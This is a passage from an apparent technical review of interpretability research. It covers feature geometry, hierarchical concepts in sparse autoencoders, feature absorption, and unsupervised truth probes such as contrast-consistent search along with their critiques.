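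Some attributes, such as word length, don't fit the grid. "Vienna" is one letter shorter than "Austria", but "Bern" is seven letters shorter than "Switzerland". Length therefore has a large interaction term in a grid of countries and capitals, which can hide a regular shift from country to capital in other directions.

Li and colleagues removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions in which known groups differ a lot from each other and vary little internally. Here the groups were relations, such as country to capital. The parallelograms and trapezoids became much clearer, but Li and colleagues show this improvement only for activations, not for latents. The method is also given the correct groups, so it will tend to tighten them on the pairs it learns from. A stronger test would choose the directions using some countries and check the parallelograms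 on others. This matters even more for an empty cell, because a researcher has to choose the directions without knowing the answer.

### The 64 elements known to Mendeleev

One experiment seems to repeat Mendeleev's achievement with a neural network. In *AI Discovering a Coordinate System of Chemical Elements*, Glushkovsky (2020) trained an autoencoder on the 64 elements known when Mendeleev drew up his table. The autoencoder learned to compress the data for each element into two numbers, its position on a map, and to reconstruct the data from that position. When Glushkovsky then gave it five elements discovered later (germanium, technetium, europium, ytterbium and rhenium), it placed them in gaps on the map.

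The result is much less impressive because the network received the number of electrons in each shell and subshell for every element. That arrangement largely determines an element's place in the modern table, and nobody in 1869 knew about electrons.

Glushkovsky also brought out the table's structure by listing electron shells from the outermost inward instead of from the nucleus outward. Lithium has shells of 2 and 1 electrons, and sodium has shells of 2, 8 and 1. The single outer electron is in the second column for lithium and the third for sodium in the original order, but in the same column for both after the rearrangement, so the similarity between the two elements is already visible in the numbers. In a trial with all 118 elements, the network given the original order produced little more than a line of elements sorted by atomic number. The table's periods and groups separated clearly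 only after the rearrangement, which Glushkovsky calls "simple yet crucial".

The network also didn't predict the five later elements. It placed germanium using the element's own electron arrangement, whereas Mendeleev described germanium before anyone had a sample. In the sibling example, this would be like measuring the vector for elder brothers and finding it near (1, 1), without having calculated (1, 1) beforehand. The placement shows that the map is regular enough for new elements to fit in, but that regularity was largely present in the inputs.

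An autoencoder can make a real prediction because it can generate data from an empty position on the map. Glushkovsky did this with a map of all 118 elements. At least 26 of the generated electron arrangements exactly matched real elements, but those elements were in the training data. A fairer experiment would use only properties that chemists could measure in 1869, as Lemes and Pino did in a 2011 study that Glushkovsky cites. It would leave germanium out, generate properties for the empty position between silicon and tin, and compare them with germanium's measured properties.

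## What a hierarchy predicts, and how features depart from it

A hierarchy supports weaker predictions than a grid. Three filled cells of a grid can fix the position of a fourth, but if we know that borzois are dogs, we can infer only that they have what all dogs have in common. Still, if a network's features follow a hierarchy, its feature for dogs should be active whenever its feature for borzois is, and its features for different breeds should respond to similar inputs. The network should also recognise a dog whose breed was missing from its training data.

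Researchers can use these expectations to decide where to look for unnamed features. Suppose the dog feature is active on 1,000 texts, and at least one feature for a known breed is active on 850 of them. The other 150 texts are about dogs in general or kinds of dog missing from the list of breeds, such as guide dogs. A researcher can read 150 texts in an afternoon. But the search works only if the dog feature is active on all texts about dogs, and SAE features are often inactive on some texts about their concept.

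### Placing unfamiliar objects

In *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*, Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested whether an image classifier can assign unfamiliar objects to the right parent category. They trained it on photographs from 15 classes arranged in a small hierarchy, with ambulances, pickups and sports cars under "vehicle". Then they showed it photographs from 15 new classes in the same broad categories, including forklifts.

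At each branching point, the classifier compares the picture with a set of prototypes, which are patches of training images such as a wheel. If z is the network's representation of a patch of the new picture and p is a prototype, their similarity is

log(1 + 1/(‖z − p‖² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The classifier keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and turns these scores into probabilities for the branches. It then multiplies the probabilities along a path:

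P(capuchin) = P(animal) × P(primate, given animal) × P(capuchin, given primate).

The classifier put 62% of the unfamiliar pictures in the right broad category, compared with 94% of the familiar ones. Guessing would get about 17% right. An ordinary network with no prototypes also scored 62%, so building the hierarchy into the network didn't improve the placement, but it did make the reasons for it visible. For example, the strongest evidence that one forklift was a vehicle was its wheel.

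A second model estimated whether an object belonged to a known subclass, so that the classifier could answer "new kind of vehicle". It was right 74% of the time on average. However, Hase and colleagues had trained it on examples of the new classes, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect a kind of vehicle that nobody had collected pictures of. The experiment also tested new inputs, which don't necessarily reveal new features. For example, a feature for wheels is enough to place a forklift correctly, without a feature for forklifts.

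### Perpendicular directions

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out how a hierarchy should appear in a language model's vectors. They studied the model's last step, which turns the activations f into a probability for each possible next token y:

P(y) = e^(f · γ(y)) / Σ e^(f · γ(y′)).

Here γ(y) is a vector that the model has learned for token y, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Park and colleagues first whitened these vectors, which means shifting and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. They then estimated a vector ℓ for each concept from the tokens that belong to it. Their theory implies that

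ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0,

so the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal" itself. In two dimensions, if ℓ_animal is (1, 0), then ℓ_mammal could be (1, 0.8) and ℓ_bird could be (1, −0.6), but neither could be (1.5, 0.8). Moving from mammals to birds changes the kind of animal without making it any more or less an animal. The theory also implies that the members of a category, such as mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, form the corners of a polytope, a shape like a triangle or pyramid in more dimensions.

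A hierarchy predicts little about an undiscovered feature. An undiscovered kind of animal would need a first coordinate of 1, but in a space of 2,048 dimensions, its other 2,047 coordinates could be anything.

Park and colleagues checked the relations on 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma and later extended the tests to Llama 3. But a follow-up, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same right angles and polytopes where no hierarchy exists. It ran the original code on five nonsense categories, each made up of about a hundred unrelated objects, and got the same result again after replacing the model's token vectors with random ones. "Joy" came out perpendicular to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

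Whitening explains much of this, because it pushes the token vectors towards being perpendicular to one another. Consider a vocabulary of six letters, a to f, in six dimensions, where whitening can give every letter its own perpendicular direction of length 1. Declare that a, b and c are "bleggs", and let ℓ_blegg be the average of their vectors. Then

ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_a − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0,

although the category is arbitrary. (The follow-up uses the sum of the three vectors, which has the right direction but is too long for the relation to hold.) Real vocabularies have more tokens than dimensions, so the right angles are only approximate. But the cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 for 2,048 dimensions. An angle of 89 degrees is what we would expect by chance. Polytopes are equally cheap, because a random point in so many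 dimensions almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others.

The criticism shows that the test can't distinguish a real hierarchy from an invented one, so whether language models have a real one remains open. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives better evidence that they do. It uses how often words appear near each other to predict that the directions of greatest variation, called principal components, separate coarse categories first and fine ones later.

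A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that among the words "cat", "dog", "oak" and "pine", two animals or two trees have a similarity of 0.8, while an animal and a tree have 0.2. Once we remove what all four words share, the direction that separates animals from trees accounts for 1 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.4 units of variation. The directions that separate cat from dog and oak from pine account for 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 units each.

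The same order from coarse to fine appeared in word embeddings for parts of WordNet and, strongly, in large language models. Nonsense categories should not produce this order, because their members' vectors would not differ systematically from one category to another. The paper concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular directions.

All these relations concern general words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method covers only single-token concepts, which excludes the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. The paper's own method learns a linear map from a specific item's activations in an earlier layer to its category's activations in a later one.

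### How a general latent loses its cases

Spelling provides a hierarchy without borderline cases, since every word that begins with "ab" begins with "a". In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng and colleagues used it to follow one general latent through SAEs of increasing size. They trained the SAEs on embeddings, here vectors that represent whole texts, and found the latent in each dictionary that best detected words beginning with "a". For embeddings from Google's Gemini model, these latents were active on the following shares of words:

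| Dictionary entries | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The 2,048-entry dictionary also had latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each active on 78% to 89% of its words. The general latent was no longer active on most of the words these specific latents covered, but it was still active on all the "ah" words, for which Peng and colleagues list no specific latent at that size. This pattern combines feature splitting with feature absorption.

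Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for sparsity favors combining the direction for a category with the direction for one of its subcategories. Suppose a network represents a text about a dog as p + d, where p is the direction for pets, d is the direction for dogs, and the two are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE can reconstruct this perfectly with two latents, one for each direction, or with a single latent for p + d. The usual sparsity penalty is λ times the sum of each latent's strength times the length of its direction, which is 2λ for the two latents but only √2 λ, or about 1.41λ, for the combined one. Some SAEs instead keep only the k most active latents for each input. In these SAEs, the combined latent uses one of the k places instead of two, which leaves a place free for something else in the text.

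Whether a general feature gets its own latent also depends on the number of dictionary entries. Peng and colleagues imagine a dictionary with only a few entries available for pets, dogs and cats. With one entry, the best choice is a latent for pets in general. With two, the best choice is one latent for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat", so no latent is active on all pets. With three, the dictionary can represent pets, dogs and cats separately. Their measurements fit this account. In the 2,048-entry dictionary, the direction of the "ab" latent was roughly 0.85 times the largest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. The general feature was still in the activations, but the SAE had distributed it among the specific latents.

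This can mislead researchers searching for unnamed features. For example, a latent may be active on pets except dogs and cats. The exception may come from the SAE's training, and the network itself may have only an ordinary feature for pets. But because the latent matches no category and a formula such as "pet AND NOT (dog OR cat)" describes it well, researchers could mistake it for an unnamed feature for unusual pets. To check, they can train a probe for "pet" on the network's activations and see whether it also detects dogs and cats.

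### Training SAEs to keep their general latents

Several designs try to prevent this. Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, come in two versions. The version by Bussmann and colleagues nests dictionaries of different sizes. Training minimises a sum of errors,

Σ_m ‖f − f̂_m‖²,

where f̂_m is the reconstruction from only the first m entries, for example the first 96, then the first 288, and so on up to the full dictionary. The first 96 entries have to reconstruct every input without help. If one of them covered pets but was inactive on dogs, they would reconstruct texts about dogs badly, whatever the later entries did. Zaigrajew and colleagues instead nest levels of sparsity. The whole dictionary is available throughout, but the SAE has to reconstruct the input from the 64 most active latents, then from the most active 128, and so on. The looser levels have room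 for both a general latent and a specific one.

Li and Ren's method, EWG-SAE, divides the dictionary into separate groups and penalises activity less in the small groups, which encourages general latents to form there. Matching-pursuit SAEs, from Costa and colleagues, select latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before selecting the one that best fits what is left. Once "pet" has been subtracted, only the part that distinguishes dogs remains, so including the general part in a dog latent would not improve the fit.

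Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built the hierarchy into the SAE itself. They relied on Park and colleagues' idea that a specific concept is the sum of a general one and a refinement, so that "corgi" is "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Each general latent j has its own small SAE for the refinements, and the reconstruction is

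f̂ = Σ_j [ z_j d_j + U_j SAE_j(V_j f) ],

where the sum runs over the k most active general latents. Latent j has the strength z_j and the direction d_j. The matrix V_j maps the activations into a space of only 4 or 8 dimensions, the small SAE picks one refinement there, and U_j maps the result back. A refinement can't be active unless its parent is.

In Gemma 2, a general latent for marriage had refinements for divorce and engagement. On a spelling test like the one above, the hierarchical SAE showed less absorption than an ordinary SAE, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary got larger. Its latents also depended somewhat less on language. Muchane and colleagues compared the eight most active latents at the end of English sentences with those at the end of their French translations. On a scale from 0 (identical sets) to 16 (no latents in common), the difference was 8.4 for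 the hierarchical SAE and 9.8 for the ordinary one.

Some of the hierarchies mix different relations. For instance, Stanford appears under "Bay Area", but it is a place in the Bay Area, not a kind of Bay Area. The evidence that the refinements make sense is also mainly selected examples, because the spelling test measures only how well the SAE keeps its general features.

### Six methods on images

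Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared an ordinary SAE with the five designs above. They began by listing what a good hierarchy requires and how to measure it without human labels:

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each latent is coherent | Similarity of the images that activate it |
| Children are more specific | Share of parent-child pairs in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
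| Siblings resemble each other | Similarity between the average images of a parent's children |
| A child implies its parent | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| The parent dominates | How often the parent is at least as active as the child, when both are active |
| Parents are refined | How often a parent is active together with at least one of its children |
| Strengths agree | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its most active child |

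As a check, they applied the test of specificity to ImageNet's hierarchy, which people had made. There, 94% of parent-child pairs passed.

They trained every SAE with about 6,144 latents, of which 64 could be active at once, on images as represented by CLIP and two other networks. Most of the designs don't produce an explicit hierarchy, so Grandien and colleagues constructed one. They made latent A a parent of latent B if A was active in at least 90% of the cases where B was, giving more weight to cases where B was strongly active. They then removed links that skipped a level, along with very small groups and latents with an enormous number of children. For CLIP, the results were:

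| SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | At the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 |
| Explicitly hierarchical | 6,137 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies have only two levels. The exception is the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, though some of its extra depth could consist of near-duplicates. About 1,700 of its latents, mostly at the lower levels, had an IoU above 0.5 with their closest sibling.

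The 90% rule produces an empty hierarchy for matching pursuit because parents and children are rarely active together. After subtracting a general latent's contribution, the SAE is less likely to choose a similar one. The empty hierarchy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the latents are poor. When Grandien and colleagues linked latents by a different measure of similarity, they obtained a hierarchy, but the child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of its pairs.

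Some of the learned groupings are informative because they differ from a dictionary's. One general latent covers birds and includes angels, probably because of their wings. Another covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, which have little in common except the word "pool". WordNet would put billiards far from swimming pools, but CLIP learned from images with captions, which explains how such different pictures could be grouped by a shared word.

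### Soft absorption

Even the better hierarchies had a problem that Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. A parent feature stays active when its child is active, but weakens as the child gets stronger. In every type of SAE with a hierarchy, a substantial number of parents were negatively correlated with their children.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let the parent have strength z and direction p, and let the child have strength y and direction d. For any number μ,

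zp + yd = (z − μy)p + y(d + μp).

The right-hand side describes an SAE whose child latent includes some of the parent's direction. Its reconstruction is exactly as good, so reconstruction error alone does not favor the left-hand side. But the parent's strength is z − μy, which falls as y rises. If z is 1 and μ is 0.8, the parent's strength is 0.6 when y is 0.5 and 0.2 when y is 1. It reaches zero at y = 1.25, where soft absorption becomes ordinary absorption.

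How strongly a general latent activates is therefore a poor measure of how general a text is. A weak "animal" activation could mean that the text hardly concerns animals, or that it focuses heavily on borzois. Checking only whether the latent is active would not reveal this.

The explicitly hierarchical SAE scored lowest on meaning. Its parents and children were active together as designed, but almost none of the children were more specific than their parents. One parent responded to scenes of the environment and pollution, but its children had no clear connection to that subject. The images for one child shared nothing recognisable. Grandien and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to incoherent children, since the measure treats any latent with dissimilar images as abstract.

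Muchane and colleagues succeeded with the same design, but the two studies tested different parts of it. The spelling test concerns the general latents, whereas the failure on images lies in the refinements. The image SAE also had far fewer general latents. It had 361, with 32 active at once, so each was active on about 9% of images on average. Muchane and colleagues' largest SAE had about 16,000, also with 32 active at once, so each was active about 0.2% of the time on average. A category that covers 9% of all images may be too broad to have sensible refinements. It would be worth repeating the comparison with many more general latents before rejecting the design.

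### Do larger dictionaries solve the problem?

Peng and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a large enough SAE recovers general and specific features together. They consider families of three features, a parent and two children, where the parent is active whenever either child is. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which family i appears, and rank the families from most to least common. If T(n) is the sum of the shares of all families after the n-th, then a dictionary with m entries recovers all three features of family i whenever

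pᵢ ≥ C · T(m/3), with m/3 rounded down.

There is room for m/3 complete families, and T(m/3) measures how often the families that don't fit appear. A family is safe if it is common compared with all of those put together. Since C is an unspecified constant, the theorem doesn't give the dictionary size needed in practice. It assumes that the activations are sums of such features and that the SAE uses the right number of latents per text. It guarantees that for each feature, some latent is active on nearly the same texts, but not that the latent activates with the right strengths, so soft absorption is still possible.

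To test the prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on about 90 million text embeddings from each of two models. They used three hierarchies whose correct answers are known:

- 26 first letters and 216 two-letter beginnings of English words
- six continents and 87 countries, using the names of 69,182 cities
- 499 biological groups from kingdoms down to genera, using the names of 123,495 species

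For each category, the latent and threshold that best fitted one half of the data were selected, and F1 was measured on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 was highest for dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 entries. Specific features didn't replace general ones as the dictionary grew, and some general features that disappeared at intermediate sizes, such as "starts with a", returned at larger sizes.

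However, the larger dictionaries also had looser sparsity, with the number of active latents rising from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the two largest. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, "starts with a" was no longer lost at intermediate sizes. They suggest that tight sparsity may be the main cause of splitting, and I think the result supports this better than it supports the idea that size alone brings a lost parent back. Tight sparsity could also explain why absorption grew with dictionary size in Muchane and colleagues' ordinary SAEs, which had 32 active latents at every size.

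In the geography test, no SAE of any size reliably detected the continent from a city's name alone, so Peng and colleagues embedded the question "what continent is [city] in", and a separate question for the country. The test therefore shows that the dictionary contains latents for both France and Europe, but not that they are active on the same text. Although every French city is in Europe, a network need not activate a representation of Europe each time it processes text about Lyon.

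Peng and colleagues also extracted a hierarchy without choosing categories beforehand. In the largest SAE for Gemini, they linked a general latent to a specific one if the general latent was active on at least about 70% of the texts that activated the specific one, and the specific latent was active on no more than half of the texts that activated the general one. This gave 114,762 pairs, some of which form chains, such as food to potatoes to hash browns, and music to jazz to John Coltrane.

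Some of the food latents would not appear in any taxonomy of food. One responds to sentences built on a template, such as "There are 111 calories in 1 cup of Cheerios", followed by the percentages of fat, carbohydrate and protein. Another responds to the standard note on American food labels about a diet of 2,000 calories. Both are easy to describe, so they are modest discoveries, but they show how a familiar category can lead to features outside the usual scheme. A researcher who started with "food" and read the latents beneath it would find them much sooner than by reading 131,072 latents in random order.

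### What the two studies disagree about

Grandien and colleagues think that the sparsity constraints central to SAE training may need rethinking, while Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs with enough entries and suitable sparsity reduce the need to build in a hierarchy. Their views partly overlap, because Grandien and colleagues also suggest that a less sparse SAE with a consistent hierarchy might be more useful than a sparser one without it. They still disagree about whether adjusting an ordinary SAE is enough.

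Their experiments can't settle this, because almost everything differs between them:

| | Grandien and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Images | Texts |
| Dictionary entries | About 6,144 | 512 to 131,072 |
| Active latents | 64 | 32 to 128 |
| Standard of success | Parents and children behave consistently | Some latent matches each known category |

A dictionary of 6,144 entries could be in the intermediate range where general latents lose their cases, although that range will depend on the data. The measures differ even more. F1 depends only on whether an activation exceeds a threshold, so soft absorption would hardly affect Peng and colleagues' scores. Grandien and colleagues don't test whether a hierarchy contains the categories people already know. A useful next experiment would be to train SAEs with 131,072 entries on images, vary the number of active latents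 separately from the dictionary size, and measure the correlation between parents and children.

The measures can easily diverge on sibling similarity. Grandien and colleagues treat a hierarchy as better if siblings respond to similar images. Peng and colleagues treat similar directions among siblings as a warning that each may have absorbed a copy of the parent. In their SAEs for Gemini, the median cosine between the directions of latents for "a" words was 0.144 with 32,768 entries and 0.008 with 131,072. These views are compatible. Dogs and cats should appear in similar pictures, but their latents need not have similar directions if a separate latent represents what the animals share.

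### Fixing the upper levels and discovering the lower ones

Grandien and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by fixing the upper levels of a hierarchy and letting the SAE discover the lower ones. For example, a researcher could use labelled pictures to train one latent to be active on all animals and another on all vehicles, then attach a set of free latents to each. The labels would protect the general latents from absorption. The free latents would subdivide the categories as the network does, without having to match known species or types of vehicle. This resembles the probe that learned only "entity" from its labels and formed its own subclasses, but it would cover many categories and also reconstruct the activations.

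Nobody has yet shown that this works. Hase and colleagues' experiment suggests testing it by leaving forklifts out of the labels and seeing whether a free latent for forklifts appears under "vehicle". The evaluation on images is a reason for caution, because forcing children to be active only with their parents did not make the children meaningful.

The choice of upper levels would matter too. If "sport" and "water" were separate parents, the SAE would probably split CLIP's "pool" category between them, and the researcher would not learn that the network had grouped billiards with swimming pools. One precaution is to leave some latents outside the fixed hierarchy and look among them for features that are active under several parents.

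## Searching for a feature by the relations it must satisfy

In a grid, the shifts between cells should add up, and in a hierarchy, a general feature should be active whenever a more specific one is. Researchers can also use many other relations to search for features, and Hänni and colleagues proposed a general procedure for this in 2023. Researchers choose one or more concepts, write down relations that the concepts' values must satisfy, and turn these into a loss, a number that is small when the relations hold. They then search the network for features that make the loss small. This search needs no labels, unlike an ordinary probe, which needs one for every training example. The search could therefore find a feature whose values nobody knows, such as the value a network assigns to each possible outcome of an action.

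### Defining a term by its role

Hänni compares the procedure to Ramsification, a method named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Scientific theories often introduce terms such as "electron" for things that nobody can observe directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) describes one account in which a theory's own axioms determine what these terms mean, as Newton's laws do for "force". Lewis (1983) defended a version in which a term's meaning is the causal role the theory gives it.

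To Ramsify a theory, we replace its new terms T₁, …, Tₙ with variables and keep the terms O₁, …, O_m that people already understood. If the theory is S(T₁, …, Tₙ, O₁, …, O_m), the result is

there are X₁, …, Xₙ such that S(X₁, …, Xₙ, O₁, …, O_m).

Hänni borrows a toy theory in which electrons have charge, things with charge tickle you, and electrons cause lightning. The Ramsified version is that there are properties X and Y such that everything with X has Y, everything with Y tickles you, and things with X cause lightning. Anyone who understands tickling and lightning can look for properties that make these claims as close to true as possible.

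Contrived properties may also satisfy the relations. If feathers tickle, Y could be "being an electron or a feather". Hänni suggests choosing only among the features that a neural network has learned, because a network is more likely to learn useful properties. Nobody has a complete list of a network's features, so researchers usually search all directions in one layer, including many that the network doesn't use.

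### Finding truth without labels

Hänni's main example is contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) for finding a language model's representation of truth. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, rather than on truth labels from people, which contain their mistakes.

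The method starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and turns each into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". One text in each pair is true, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The model's activations for the two texts are f⁺ and f⁻. Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each f⁺ and the average of all the "No" activations from each f⁻, since otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the answer word itself. A linear probe then turns the activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the texts are true. The loss for one pair is

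[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises inconsistency, meaning probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises low confidence, because otherwise a probe could satisfy the first term by always outputting 0.5.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Inconsistency | Lack of confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
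| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first row is a good pair and the second is a bad one. The last row has the same loss as the first but gives the opposite answer, so the loss can't determine which end of the scale is "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy, which requires some labels. They say conjunctions could in principle identify the "true" end, presumably because "A and B" is true only if both parts are.

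CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Probes trained on one dataset usually worked on the others, even when the task was quite different. Burns and colleagues also tried the direction along which the differences f⁺ − f⁻ vary most. This method ignores the consistency requirement but still scored 70.1%, which suggests that the logical relation contributed little.

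### Many features satisfy the same relations

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the relations don't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property h of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, and write it as 1 or 0. Let p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0 = 0,

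so a probe for even numbers of letters has a perfect loss.

A second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. It uses a symmetrical confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², which Farquhar and colleagues introduced to correct a bias towards low probabilities. Suppose a probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 for a pair. Replacing these with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer but leaves the loss at 0.01 + 0.01. By doing this for selected questions, we can make any probe give whatever answers we like with the same loss.

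Ramsification faces a similar objection in philosophy, which *Ramsey sentences, structural realism and trivial realization* (2005) traces to Max Newman's review of Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*. The objection is that if any collection of objects can count as a property, then properties with the required structure almost always exist, so saying that they exist tells us hardly anything.

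The theorems don't show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training will find it. A linear probe on thousands of activations can usually fit any labelling of a few hundred pairs, but a probe fitted to an arbitrary labelling would fail on new questions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also tested what CCS finds in practice.

They began with film reviews, which CCS could sort into positive and negative. They then added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while many probes perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The probes may instead have detected whether the final label matched the word attributed to Alice,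 which would give the same results.

In another experiment, the prompt contained worked examples in which Alice classified every text correctly except those about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not give her opinion on the text being classified. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers for companies but stayed accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

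### Why prominent features win

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain why CCS tends to find prominent features. On five datasets where CCS normally works well, they trained probes with only one of its two loss terms. The confidence term alone gave average accuracies of 81% to 100%, and the consistency term alone gave 60% to 70%. A probability near 0 or 1 requires activations that extend far along the probe's direction, so the confidence term favours directions along which activations vary a lot. A direction along which activations hardly vary can satisfy the consistency term, since every probability is then close to 0.5.

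Schouten and Bloem's alternative is to look for a direction θ of length 1 that makes

Σᵢ (θ · fᵢ⁺)(θ · fᵢ⁻)

as negative as possible. A pair at 2 and −2 along this direction contributes −4, and a pair at 2 and 2 contributes +4. This is an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and yields a ranked list of perpendicular directions instead of a single probe.

The list was useful on COPA, a dataset of questions about causes and effects, where CCS did little better than guessing. The best direction separated unpleasant answers from pleasant ones. For a prompt about a host serving dinner, "His guests went hungry" was at one end and "His guests were gracious" was at the other. The second direction predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy. On another dataset, of statements about which country a city is in, the first three directions tracked whether the statement was true, whether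 it would be true without any "not", and whether it contained a "not".

The result on COPA is a modest success for someone looking for unspecified features, although it would be a failure for someone building a lie detector. A search for anything that takes opposite values in the two texts found sentiment, which nobody had asked for. The method would have found the same direction even if sentiment had no name, but the researcher would still have to interpret it by reading examples, as with any latent.

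### Replies to the objection

One reply is to add more relations. Hänni suggests requiring the feature to respect other rules of logic, such as the rule that if A and "if A then B" are true, B must be true. A random label like "Banana" would fail such tests. But Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist, because representing the beliefs of many people and groups is useful to a language model, and any reasonably consistent set of beliefs would pass. They also reject Burns's suggestion that such features are few enough to list and check one by one. Their objection seems right about truth in particular, since no rule of logic identifies whose beliefs a feature represents.

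Hänni proposes restricting the search to features the network has learned, which would exclude most of the arbitrary properties in the theorems. SAEs now supply imperfect lists of candidate features. But sentiment is also a learned feature, and Alice's opinion may be one, so the restriction would not exclude the competing features that caused problems in the experiments.

A researcher could instead try to remove the prominent competing features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the pairs into clusters and normalising the activations within each cluster, so that the probe no longer picks up differences between clusters. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues ran limited trials of this method in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), and the results didn't change their conclusions about how hard the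 problem is.

Their main tests covered CCS and several other methods that use no labels or only labels from an easier task. When prompts for mathematics problems indicated that a character agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because these features are less prominent. The methods also had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. All but one type of method predicted the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. Combining many probes, or adding labels from an easy task, helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues did not test relations more sophisticated than those in CCS, so more relations might still help.

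*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses consistency differently and gets better results. Its method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it reached 90.9%, compared with 63.0% for CCS. However, the method outputs labels, so a researcher would still have to find the corresponding feature in the activations.

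A third reply is to test the direction causally. If the network uses what the direction represents, changing the activations along it should change the network's behavior. This test would expose a direction that merely happens to fit the relations, but it might not distinguish truth from sentiment, since both can affect the output. Schouten and Bloem add that the best direction for reading a feature may differ from the best direction for changing it. In the earlier example with cats and happiness, the probe (1, −0.75) read the cat feature correctly, but the feature's own direction was (1, 0). Their method returns a single direction for both purposes, so an intervention could fail just because the direction was slightly wrong.

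### Utilities and conserved quantities

Hänni lists several other concepts that might be identifiable by their relations, without reporting experiments on them. One is utility, the value that an agent assigns to outcomes. Suppose a lottery L gives outcome A with probability q and outcome B otherwise. A utility u should satisfy

u(L) = q · u(A) + (1 − q) · u(B).

A researcher could describe many lotteries to a language model and search for a feature that obeys this equation. If the search worked, the feature would reveal the model's preferences without anyone having to guess them. But the expected value of any quantity obeys the same equation. If A brings four umbrellas and B brings none, a lottery with equal chances of each brings two on average, whether or not the model values umbrellas. Hänni acknowledges this and suggests using prompts or further training to make preferences more prominent.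 The tendency to find prominent features would then help the search, but the researcher would need other evidence that preferences had become the most prominent.

Conserved quantities are more promising for finding something unnamed. Physicists have found that energy, momentum and a few other quantities stay the same as an isolated system changes. Hänni proposes training a network to predict how a physical system evolves, then searching for features that stay constant over time but vary between random states. For a feature g and a system in state s_t at time t, one way to write this is to minimise

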